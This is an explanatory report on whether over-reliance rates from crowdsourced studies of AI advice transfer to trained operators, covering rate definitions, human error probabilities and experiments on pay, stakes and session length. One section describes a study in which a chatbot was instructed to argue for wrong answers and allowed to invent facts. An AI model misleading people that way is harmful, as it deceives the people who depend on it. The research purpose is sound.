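# Transferring Results from Crowdsourced Studies of AI Advice to Professional Operators

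## What studies of AI advice measure and what it means to transfer a result

AI decision support is software that gives a recommendation, score or prediction to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked suspicious regions, or a caseworker sees a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator to a home. The person is there partly as a safeguard, because they can reject wrong advice. To estimate the risk of the whole arrangement, a safety analyst therefore needs to know the probability that a trained operator who receives wrong AI advice accepts it.

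Few published figures show how often trained operators follow wrong AI advice. Most come from lay participants, meaning people with no professional training in the task, whom researchers usually recruit and pay through an online pool such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices online with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials and went along with it in the other 60%. An analyst would hesitate to use 60% in a risk model of a reactor control room, but it is less obvious what figure to use instead. That depends first on what the 60% counts.

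### The standard experiment

The design is older than AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to research on human advice, in which a "judge" has to decide something and an "advisor" offers an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. Versions with an AI as the advisor multiplied around 2020. A trial usually runs like this:

1. The participant sees a case, say a hotel review that may be genuine or fake.
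2. The participant gives a first judgement: fake.
3. The AI's advice appears: genuine. An explanation may come with it.
4. The participant gives a final judgement, either keeping the first answer or changing it.

In these studies, researchers know the correct answer for every case, so they can measure exactly how often the AI was wrong and what people did when it was, which is rarely possible in a workplace.

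The four steps make up a sequential design. A concurrent design leaves out step 2, so the participant sees the case and the advice together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, nearly all with lay participants. Twenty used sequential designs and four used concurrent ones, with some using both. The first judgement is valuable because it shows roughly what the person would have done alone, but it may also distort the result, because people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. Operators at work often see the case and the advice together, so a sequential experiment may understate how often they accept wrong advice.

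Most of these studies use tasks that a newcomer can start within minutes. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists tasks such as guessing from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, spotting deceptive hotel reviews, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Invented tasks let researchers control what participants know beforehand, but Lai and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to real applications. They also say that a task's risk and the expertise it requires both matter when generalising from one task to another.

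These experiments measure reliance, the observed behaviour of following AI advice. Trust is an attitude, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The two are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey showing that operators are wary of a system is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors.

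### From counts to rates

Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both are conditional rates, so each has its own denominator. The invented counts below show the arithmetic for 1,000 decisions on yes-or-no questions, with an AI that is right 750 times.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final answer follows advice | Final answer goes against advice |
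|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 510 | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 140 | 100 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 64 | 96 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 790 | 210 |

- Overall reliance is 790 out of 1,000, or 79%.
- Over-reliance takes only the 250 cases in which the AI was wrong. People followed it in 64 + 86 = 150 of them, which is 60%.
- Under-reliance takes only the 750 cases in which the AI was right. People went against it in 10 + 100 = 110 of them, which is 14.7%.

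Overall reliance, the share of AI advice that people follow, is nearly useless to a safety analyst because the same level of reliance can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. They end up 100% accurate if they reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% accurate if they reject only right advice.

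Papers differ even in how they define "over-reliance." *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only for cases in which people began with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. In the table, that happened in 64 of 160 possible cases, or 40%. A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 64 by all 400 cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 16%. The same data can therefore yield an over-reliance rate of 60%, 40% or 16%, and an analyst who copies a figure from an abstract without finding its denominator could be off by a factor of nearly four even before trying to transfer the result.

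The gap between 60% and 40% comes from the 90 cases in the bottom row, where the person had already made the AI's mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, because the person may have ignored the advice and kept their first answer. These cases still count towards the total risk, since the wrong decision goes through either way. The harm that the AI adds is better measured by comparing the final decisions with the first judgements. People were wrong in 90 of the 250 cases (36%) before seeing the advice and in 150 (60%) afterwards.

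In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions, which judge reliance by whether the advice turned out right, confuse misjudging how good the AI is in general with failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice case by case. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and over-reliance as doing so more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would.

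Guo and colleagues' definition can reverse the conclusion about whether people rely on the AI too much. In the table, people sided with the AI in 204 of the 400 disagreements, or 51%, although the AI was right in 240 of them. If nothing about the cases hinted at which advice was bad, the rational policy would be to follow the AI every time and score 75%, while these people scored 74%. By Guo and colleagues' standard, they under-rely on the AI even though they accept 60% of its wrong advice. This framework is better for explaining why a person and an AI perform badly together and what might help. The cruder conditional rate is better for estimating risk, because an accepted error causes harm whether or not accepting it was reasonable.

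The share of all decisions that follow wrong advice equals the over-reliance rate, which is conditional on the AI being wrong, multiplied by the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and people accept 60% of its errors, 15% of all decisions follow wrong advice. If the AI were wrong once in a hundred cases, the figure would be 0.6%, provided people still accepted 60% of the errors. They might accept more, because they would have had less reason to stay alert.

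### Human error probabilities

Analysts of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems use their own terms for such rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes human reliability analysis as the study of what affects human performance and how much people contribute to a system's overall risk. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of times people fail at a task divided by the number of times they perform it, in a given context.

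Error rates depend heavily on the task and the context. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC compilation of error data, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra quote rates from maintenance work in German nuclear plants. Workers made an error once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, once in 33 when connecting a cable to a control cabinet, and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies. These rates differ seventyfold within one industry, so no single error rate describes trained operators in general.

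A performance-influencing factor is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP. Xing and colleagues use a list of 20, including training, time pressure, fatigue, task complexity and interface quality. A factor's effect is expressed as a multiplier, which is the error rate with the factor present divided by the error rate without it. In one of their examples, pilots reading back instructions from air traffic control made errors 3.6% of the time when a transmission contained five key messages and 23% when it contained fifteen, a multiplier of about 6.4. The NRC's method for event and condition assessment calculates HEPs from such factors, and a later section covers the formulas.

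Over-reliance fits this scheme fairly well. Each piece of wrong advice is an opportunity for error, and each acceptance of it is an error. In a simulator study of reactor operation, *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) counted an error even if the participant later corrected it. But experiments on AI advice usually score the final answer, so they miss errors that the participant corrects in time.

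Analysts in this field already borrow data across populations. Xing and colleagues pool plant records and simulator data with laboratory experiments, data from other industries and expert judgement, because no single source is large enough. Park and colleagues note that several widely used methods still rely on a dataset from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, most of it from outside the nuclear industry. It is therefore fair to judge a lay experiment on AI advice by how it compares with the evidence analysts already use.

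### Two meanings of omission and commission

Studies of nuclear operator error and studies of automation bias both sort errors into omissions and commissions, but define them differently. In nuclear error counts, as Park and colleagues describe them, an omission is a skipped task and a commission is a task done wrongly, such as by using the wrong control, following the wrong order, acting too early or doing too much. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In that research, an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong advice.

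The same error can count as an omission in one field and a commission in the other. Suppose an AI wrongly tells an operator that a valve check is unnecessary, and the operator skips it. A nuclear analyst would record an omission because a required step is missing, while an automation-bias researcher would record a commission because the operator followed bad advice. Merging the two kinds of table by their column headings would therefore combine different kinds of error.

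### Four differences between lay participants and operators

Online participants differ from professional operators in expertise, incentives, stakes and familiarity with the task. Each difference can make operators safer or less safe, so a rate measured in lay participants is not necessarily a cautious upper limit for operators.

People with expertise can judge a case without help, so they can recognise when advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely on AI more heavily, especially as the task becomes more complex. But the errors an AI makes at work may not resemble its errors in an experiment. If a screening program misses only the faintest tumours, it fails on the cases that radiologists also find hardest, whereas an experimenter may select many AI errors that a specialist would catch at once. Experts may also be quicker to dismiss all advice, right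 or wrong, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

Incentives can push both crowdsourced participants and professional operators to accept AI advice, though the usual worry is about participants. A participant paid a fixed fee gains by finishing quickly, and agreeing with the AI is quick. An operator has more reason to check, because a bad decision can lead to the loss of a licence. But operators also have workloads to get through, and one who wrongly overrides a documented recommendation may have more to explain than one who wrongly follows it. A participant who will never meet the experimenter does not face that pressure to accept the advice.

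Stakes are the real consequences of a wrong decision, for the decider or for others. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and as less likely to over-rely when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are rating the mood of a tweet. High stakes also bring stress, which analysts treat as a cause of error; Park and colleagues give the example of a method that multiplies the human error probability by five when stress is extreme. Where a missed fault could be catastrophic, a sensible operator will act on doubtful alarms and distrust doubtful all-clears. Higher stakes could therefore make operators more likely to accept false alarms and less likely to accept false all-clears, and a single over-reliance rate would hide both changes.

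Familiarity is different from expertise, and the NRC lists "scenario familiarity" separately from "training". Many lay people have shopped for a used car, while a licensed operator may never have faced a particular accident outside a simulator. With practice, people learn what a normal case looks like and where a given aid tends to fail, but also that the aid is usually right. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiment used an AI that was wrong in one case in four, whereas an operator whose system has been right for months has had that time to learn not to check it.

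Online participants and working professionals differ in knowledge, pay, practice and the consequences they face. If the professionals do better, an analyst cannot determine from the comparison alone which of these differences improved their performance, or whether one of them worsened it.

### Direction, multiplier and absolute rate

Transfer means using a result from one population and setting to predict the result in another. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, so acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. Three things could be transferred from this experiment, which are the direction of the effect, upward; the multiplier, 62.3 divided by 60.0, or about 1.04; and the absolute rate with explanations, 62.3%.

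An analyst who borrows the direction of the result has to assume only that explanations would also make operators accept wrong advice more often. Borrowing the multiplier requires assuming that explanations would raise the operators' rate by the same proportion, whatever that rate is. Borrowing the absolute rate requires assuming that operators accept wrong advice as often as people guessing car prices do, so that the four differences either do not matter or happen to cancel out.

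An example from outside AI shows how the three can come apart. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment on how task complexity and experience affect drivers, with these mean error rates:

| Drivers | Low complexity | High complexity | Multiplier for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High experience | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Low experience | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

The direction of the effect transfers because complexity made both groups worse. Suppose an analyst knew only the figures for inexperienced drivers and the 0.12 for experienced drivers on the simpler task, and wanted to estimate the experienced drivers' rate on the more complex task. Applying the inexperienced drivers' multiplier gives 0.18, and copying their absolute rate gives 0.32. The true value is 0.25. The multiplier therefore errs in the dangerous direction here, by underestimating the rate, though it may seem more careful because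 it starts from the experienced drivers' own figure.

Part of the reason is that no error rate can exceed 1, and this limit matters more for AI advice. If lay participants already accept 60% of wrong advice, no condition can multiply that rate by more than 1.67, whereas a 2% rate could rise by a factor of 50. Lay experiments with high error rates will therefore tend to produce small multipliers, even for conditions that could greatly increase the error rate of operators who start from a low one.

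Adding the difference would have worked better for the drivers. The sum of 0.12 and the 0.11 that complexity added for the inexperienced group is 0.23. Xing and colleagues mention a small review in which adding the effects of several factors fitted their combined effect better than multiplying them, though they find no single rule in the wider literature. But addition works poorly for rare errors. Adding 11 percentage points to the one-in-490 rate for circuit breakers would increase it fiftyfold.

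The direction of an effect is the safest of the three to transfer, but even it may not hold for a new group. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in clinical imaging in which more detailed AI output helped the less experienced users most. An effect that shrinks with experience may disappear or reverse in specialists, and an experiment without specialists cannot rule that out.

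## Online experiments with lay participants

Most experiments on AI advice do not include specialists. Lai and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers and found that many of the tasks require training in fields such as law, medicine or finance, yet "experts are seldom the subjects of study." Researchers tend to choose a task because a public dataset exists for it. For practical reasons, some then recruit crowdworkers, even where the real user would be a judge or a doctor.

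A later review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), covers 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, mostly from Mechanical Turk. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, and Müller presumes that these were laypeople too, which would bring the share to 78%. Only six studies (8.8%) used experts in the subject of the images. Raees and Papangelis found lay users or crowdworkers in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, with an average sample of about 309 people. Most of those studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, so the practice continued after it was criticized. Half of them acknowledge it as a limitation.

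### Guessing incomes

Income prediction became a standard task because a public extract of the 1994 US census provides the correct answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used an early and much-copied design in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They showed 72 Mechanical Turk workers a table of eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers had no experience of the task, so the table also listed, for each fact, how many people in ten with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. Everyone also received 20 practice cases with answers.

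Each worker then judged 40 cases. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, chose between their answer and the AI's, and learned which answer was correct. There were eight conditions, with nine workers in each. The conditions differed in whether workers saw the AI's answer, whether they saw its confidence in that answer, and whether they knew a fact that the AI lacked.

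On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the scores switched at about the same rate regardless of the AI's confidence. Yet showing the scores did not make final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so workers who rightly distrusted the AI had no better answer of their own.

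A specialist should differ from these workers in knowing things the AI does not, and the researchers tried to imitate this. They hid marital status, the most informative fact, from one version of the AI and told the workers that they knew something it did not. This had no significant effect on how often they switched. However, the imitation was weak because the AI was almost as accurate without the fact (83% on test data, against 84% with it). Knowing it therefore gave workers little help in correcting the AI's mistakes, whereas an experienced operator might know much more that would help.

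The mix of errors was also artificial. The AI's accuracy fell from 84% to 75% because the researchers deliberately included many cases on which it was unsure, drawing eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. If its confidence scores matched its real accuracy as well as they report, a worker saw about 3.6 errors in the lowest band (45% of cases) but only 0.4 in the highest (5%). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about confident errors, which may be the hardest for an operator to catch.

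### Assistants that are consistently wrong

The income experiment gave feedback after every case, which few workplaces can do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that feedback matters. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant's original answer.

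The most informative version, with 420 psychology undergraduates, used a fifth question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. These are the shares who gave up their right answer:

| Form of advice | Previous four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
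|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | All right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they learned to discount an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback and used questions that students had been unsure about, the chatbot persuaded students about 89% of the time, regardless of its record.

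People may still follow an assistant's advice after noticing that it is unreliable. In another version, students learned after each of four conversations that the chatbot had been wrong. They rated it as frequently wrong, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but still adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time.

These rates need careful interpretation because the chatbot was told to persuade and allowed to invent facts. A faulty decision aid usually just displays its wrong answer, so the one-line hints more closely resemble a risk score or a marked scan. The conversations are more relevant to operators who consult a chatbot. Only the last of the four experiments used an online pool, Prolific. In that experiment, participants who had answered correctly gave way to a chatbot's false argument 63% of the time and to another participant's 33% of the time.

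### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that Mechanical Turk workers had invented. A simple classifier trained on most of these reviews labeled about 87% of the rest correctly. For each condition, they recruited 80 workers, who each saw three examples and then judged whether 20 reviews were genuine. The design was concurrent, meaning that workers saw any machine assistance together with the review.

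Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Showing them the AI's verdict raised this to 61.9%, and adding a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%. Showing the verdict with a heatmap of the words that had most influenced the AI gave 72.5%. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 87%.

The printed averages also make it possible to work out the over-reliance rate for the heatmap condition. Participants there followed 78.7% of all advice. Let *r* be the share of right advice they accepted and *w* the share of wrong advice. A participant ends up correct by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so:

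- Advice followed: 0.87*r* + 0.13*w* = 0.787
- Correct decisions: 0.87*r* + 0.13(1 − *w*) = 0.725

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.13(2*w* − 1) = 0.062, so *w* is about 0.74 and *r* about 0.79. Participants accepted about 74% of wrong advice and 79% of right advice, so they could barely distinguish right advice from wrong.

People in that position seem to have relied on whatever else was on the screen. Shading random words made them follow the AI more often than they did with no shading, and so did telling them that the AI was 50% accurate, although such advice would be worthless on a question with two answers. The 74% is best read as how people behave when they have almost no independent means of judging the case. It might apply to an operator facing a case entirely outside their experience, but it is a poor guide to routine work.

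*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different figure from a much larger analysis. It combined the hotel-review data with nine other datasets, for a total of 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets are medical and supply about 30% of the decisions. When the AI disagreed with a person whose initial answer was right, the person switched to the AI's answer only 20% of the time.

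That looks like vigilance, but people were almost as stubborn when the AI was right and they were wrong, adopting its answer only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues separate the two tendencies with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell a signal from noise. It converts each acceptance rate into a *z*-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. Discrimination is the difference between the scores:

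*d′* = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

For the pooled rates, sensitivity is *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20), or −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43, where zero would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad. Bias is minus the average of the two scores, here 0.63, and a positive value means a tendency to reject advice. Participants therefore rejected wrong advice more because they were reluctant to change their minds than because they were skilled at spotting errors. Their 80% rejection rate for wrong advice overstates how well they detected the AI's mistakes.

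The 20% also excludes cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, whereas the 74% includes them. The differences that Berger and colleagues report imply that, across all cases in which the AI was wrong, people with advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people without it.

### How often the AI errs, and how

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than most workplaces would tolerate, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. Each of Lai and Tan's participants received wrong advice about 2.6 times, which gave roughly 208 decisions with wrong advice per condition. If the AI had erred once in 100 cases, the 80 people in each condition would have made only 16 such decisions, and reaching 208 would have taken 1,040 people.

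Frequent errors affect reliance most when people find out about them. When Jones and colleagues gave feedback, the chatbot's success at changing students' minds rose from 80% to 95% over four conversations when it was always right, and fell from 77% to 54% when it was right half the time. Without feedback, the two rates did not diverge in this way. An experiment with frequent errors and feedback may therefore understate over-reliance on a system that almost never fails.

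The kind of error matters too. In 7 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, the researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves instead of using a real model. Lai and colleagues note that this gives full control over accuracy, error types and explanations, but that it is hard to imitate a real model convincingly. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs. In one planted error, the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognized. Most adults could catch that mistake, while the real income classifier's errors gave people much less to notice.

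### Proxy tasks

Many experiments replace the decision with a proxy task, usually predicting the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with the real decision, using the same 24 photographs of meals for both. In the proxy task, Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted whether the AI would put the meal above a given percentage of fat. In the real task, participants made that judgement themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help them.

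The explanations either listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised or showed four meals that it considered similar. Participants in the proxy task preferred and trusted the explanations showing similar meals. Those making real decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. A designer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have chosen the safer explanation by luck, while one who asked real decision-makers which explanation they trusted would have chosen the less safe one.

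Buçinca and colleagues argue that a proxy task forces people to study the AI, whereas someone with a decision to make can ignore it or accept its answer without much thought. In Müller's review, 54.4% of the studies used only tasks focused on the AI. When saliency maps helped in those tasks, it was usually because the AI was wrong. In tasks focused on the image itself, which are closer to what a radiologist does, the maps usually helped when the AI was right. An analyst who relies on proxy tasks could therefore conclude that saliency maps protect against over-reliance, even though the evidence from actual decisions gives little support for that.

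### Session length

Participants typically work through 20 to 50 cases in one sitting, so boredom might explain some over-reliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by asking people to identify the occupations of 50 strangers from short biographies. One group did all 50 in a single session, while the other did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Each set of five contained exactly one wrong answer from the AI, so the researchers could track over-reliance as the series went on.

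Over-reliance rose among participants who did the work in a single session. The regression implies that they accepted about 47% of wrong answers in the first set and 60% in the tenth. They also worked faster as they went. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. Participants' overall rates of over-reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, and the regression estimated a higher average rate for the group with short sessions. Over-reliance fell slightly over the series for people who had short sessions and no explanations, but with only 47 participants across four conditions, this may not mean much.

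The experiment cannot distinguish fatigue from growing trust, partly because participants found ten separate sessions annoying too. The difference matters for operators because fatigue, unlike growing trust, would wear off between shifts.

### Data quality in participant pools

Some online participants do not read the questions. Researchers usually look for them with an attention check, a question so easy that only a careless person should fail it. Buçinca and colleagues asked things such as the colour of the sky, and dropped 17 of the 200 workers in their proxy task. The exclusions in Jones and colleagues' four experiments give more recent figures:

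| Pool | Participants | Failed attention check | Admitted using outside sources | Answered too fast | Total excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, experiment 1 | 140 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 12.1% |
| Students, experiment 2 | 144 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 11.1% |
| Students, experiment 3 | 486 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 13.4% |
| Prolific, experiment 4 | 401 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3.7% |

By these measures, the paid online participants gave cleaner data than the students. They may have taken more care, or just had more practice at passing checks.

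The checks are weaker against participants who use chatbots to answer. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", which a current chatbot can answer. The figures for outside sources count only participants who admitted using them, so 4 in 401 is a minimum. Automated accounts pose a similar problem. The Prolific experiment had a rule to exclude anyone who averaged fewer than 20 typed characters per conversation, but nobody fell below that limit. The rule would stop a simple script, but not one that uses a language model to write its replies.

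Repeat participation is easier to control within a single study than across studies. Lai and Tan let each worker take part only once, so nobody could appear in two conditions. But this rule does not keep out people who have learned from similar experiments elsewhere to expect planted errors. They may be more suspicious of AI advice than newcomers.

These problems can raise or lower a measured rate. Suppose genuine participants accept 20% of wrong advice and 10% of the sample is not genuine. If the non-genuine participants click at random between two options, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. If they accept everything, it is 28%. If they consult a better chatbot and never accept wrong advice, it is 18%.

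An analyst could tolerate errors of that size unless the true rate is low. Suppose the true rate is 1% and 5% of the sample accepts everything. The measured rate is then about 6%. If some condition tripled the true rate to 3%, the measured rate would rise only to about 7.9%, an apparent multiplier of 1.3 instead of 3. Online pools are therefore badly suited to measuring the small error probabilities that analysts hope to find in trained operators.

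### What random assignment can settle

Random assignment is the great strength of these experiments because it lets researchers change one thing and see what it causes. Jones and colleagues first compared students who had feedback in one experiment with students who had none in another. The groups took part at different times, so a change in students' attitudes to AI could have explained the result. In a third experiment, they assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern, which rules that explanation out.

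Large samples also help. With 80 people per condition, Lai and Tan could show that meaningful shading made people follow the AI more often than random shading did (78.7% against 73.4%). Studies of specialists rarely have so many participants. The medical datasets that Berger and colleagues used include one with 20 dermatologists and another with 10 colonoscopy experts.

But the experiments do not yield a single lay rate that an analyst could adjust for operators:

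| Source | Situation | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | One-line hint against a confident right answer, after four wrong hints with feedback | 6% |
| Berger and colleagues | Advice against a right first answer, ten datasets including medical ones | 20% |
| Jones and colleagues | Chatbot arguing against a confident right answer, Prolific | 63% |
| Zhang, Tong and colleagues | All wrong advice, start to end of one session | 47% to 60% |
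| Lai and Tan | All wrong advice, with people no better than chance alone | 74% |

Much of this twelvefold range probably reflects differences in whether people had a sound answer of their own, what form the advice took, and which cases the researchers counted. Before applying a figure to a professional operator, an analyst would need to check that the study matches the operator's situation on all three, and even then would not know how expertise affects the result.

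Berger and colleagues took the five datasets in which the same people judged cases with and without advice, and split the people in each into thirds by their accuracy without advice. The better performers were also more accurate with advice, but they showed no systematic difference in how well they told good advice from bad or in how readily they accepted it. If the same were true of trained operators, expertise would reduce the number of errors they accept mainly by making them more likely to have the right answer before they see the AI's advice. Lay acceptance rates for cases where the person and the AI disagree would then transfer better than lay acceptance rates for all wrong advice. However, the comparison is only within each dataset, so it cannot show whether professionals handle advice differently from amateurs.

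## Online experiments that vary pay, stakes and familiarity

Researchers who cannot recruit operators can still give lay participants one of the conditions operators work under, by paying them more, fining them for mistakes, having an evaluator watch them, or choosing a task they already know. If larger payments hardly change how often people make mistakes, small payments are a poor explanation for the high error rates in lay experiments. An analyst then has less reason to assume that operators will do better just because they have more at stake.

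### How the experiments pay people

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 crowdsourced studies of AI-assisted decisions paid their participants. Fifty-two of the papers mention a bonus, and the other 45 (46%) do not.

Some of the review's subtotals do not add up. It gives 41 papers that mention only a flat fee. But 83 papers mention a flat fee and 47 of those also mention a bonus, so the figure should be 36. (Forty-one is the number of papers that mention just one of the two, whichever it is.) The review also counts 88 papers that describe pay and 8 that do not, which is one short of 97. The corrected breakdown is:

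| Pay reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Flat fee and bonus | 47 |
| Flat fee only | 36 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| Nothing | 8 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 |
| Total | 97 |

At least 45 studies report no bonus for accuracy. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 52 bonuses rewarded people for finishing a survey or depended partly on luck. Kaur and colleagues give no total for accuracy bonuses alone.

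When researchers rewarded accuracy, the amounts were small. One study paid five cents for each correct label, and another paid $1 if a randomly chosen prediction was right. A third paid $5 to anyone who scored above 65%, which gives people no reason to take extra care if they are already well above that score or have no hope of reaching it. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount.

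A small bonus can give participants little financial reason to check an AI's answers. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) paid 200 Prolific participants £2.00, plus a penny per correct answer, to identify people's occupations from short biographies. Participants earned an average of £8.06 an hour, or about 0.22 pence a second, so a penny was worth about four and a half seconds of their time. If checking the AI's answer raised the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, the check earned an average of 0.2 pence, which is less than one second's pay. People who checked carefully must have had other reasons, such as interest, conscience or fear of losing their good standing on Prolific.

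Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss whether pay affected their results, and the few experiments that varied it had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues cite one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least within the narrow range tested. The two experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

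### Bonuses, deductions and time limits

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) raised the stakes of spotting fake hotel reviews. Each of 302 Prolific workers judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct final answer normally earned $0.50. For eight reviews, a wrong answer also cost $0.80, and for another eight, workers earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. About a third of the workers saw no explanation of the advice, about a third saw the influential words highlighted, and the rest read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

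The deduction increased the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, and people did take more care. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, and the effect on reliance depended on the explanation:

| Explanation | Accepting right advice after a wrong first answer | Keeping a right first answer against wrong advice |
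|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Down 6% |
| Highlighted words | Up | No change |
| ChatGPT text | Down 5% | Down 8% |

Haduong and Smith rejected their hypothesis that the threat of losing money would improve reliance. But the table is weak evidence that the threat made reliance worse, since the type of pressure did not significantly predict either measure in their regressions. Each person also received wrong advice on only four reviews per condition. People get about 55% of these reviews right unaided, so each person would have had roughly two right answers per condition that wrong advice could change.

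That 55% also helps to explain why the bonus had so little effect. The AI was 86% accurate on ordinary test data, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants would have scored 50% by always copying the AI and about 55% by ignoring it, so even those who badly wanted the bonus had no dependable way to earn it. The researchers also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, so nobody could lose money.

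The time limit had a clearer effect and lowered accuracy. People rushed even though they had time to spare, averaging 20 seconds per review compared with 30 when they had no limit. Under the limit, people who saw either kind of explanation accepted correct advice less often and gave up their own correct answers more often. One participant reported simply going with the AI's decision in the timed cases.

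Operators often work to deadlines, so the direction of this result is worth taking at least as a warning. But Haduong and Smith expect experts to behave differently, partly because expertise can protect against stress.

### Payments worth a month's income

An 80-cent deduction is too small to show what people would do if a mistake mattered to them. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) came closer with an experiment in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. In it, 1,236 university students answered questions that people often get wrong, starting with two that carried no bonus. For two more questions, the researchers randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

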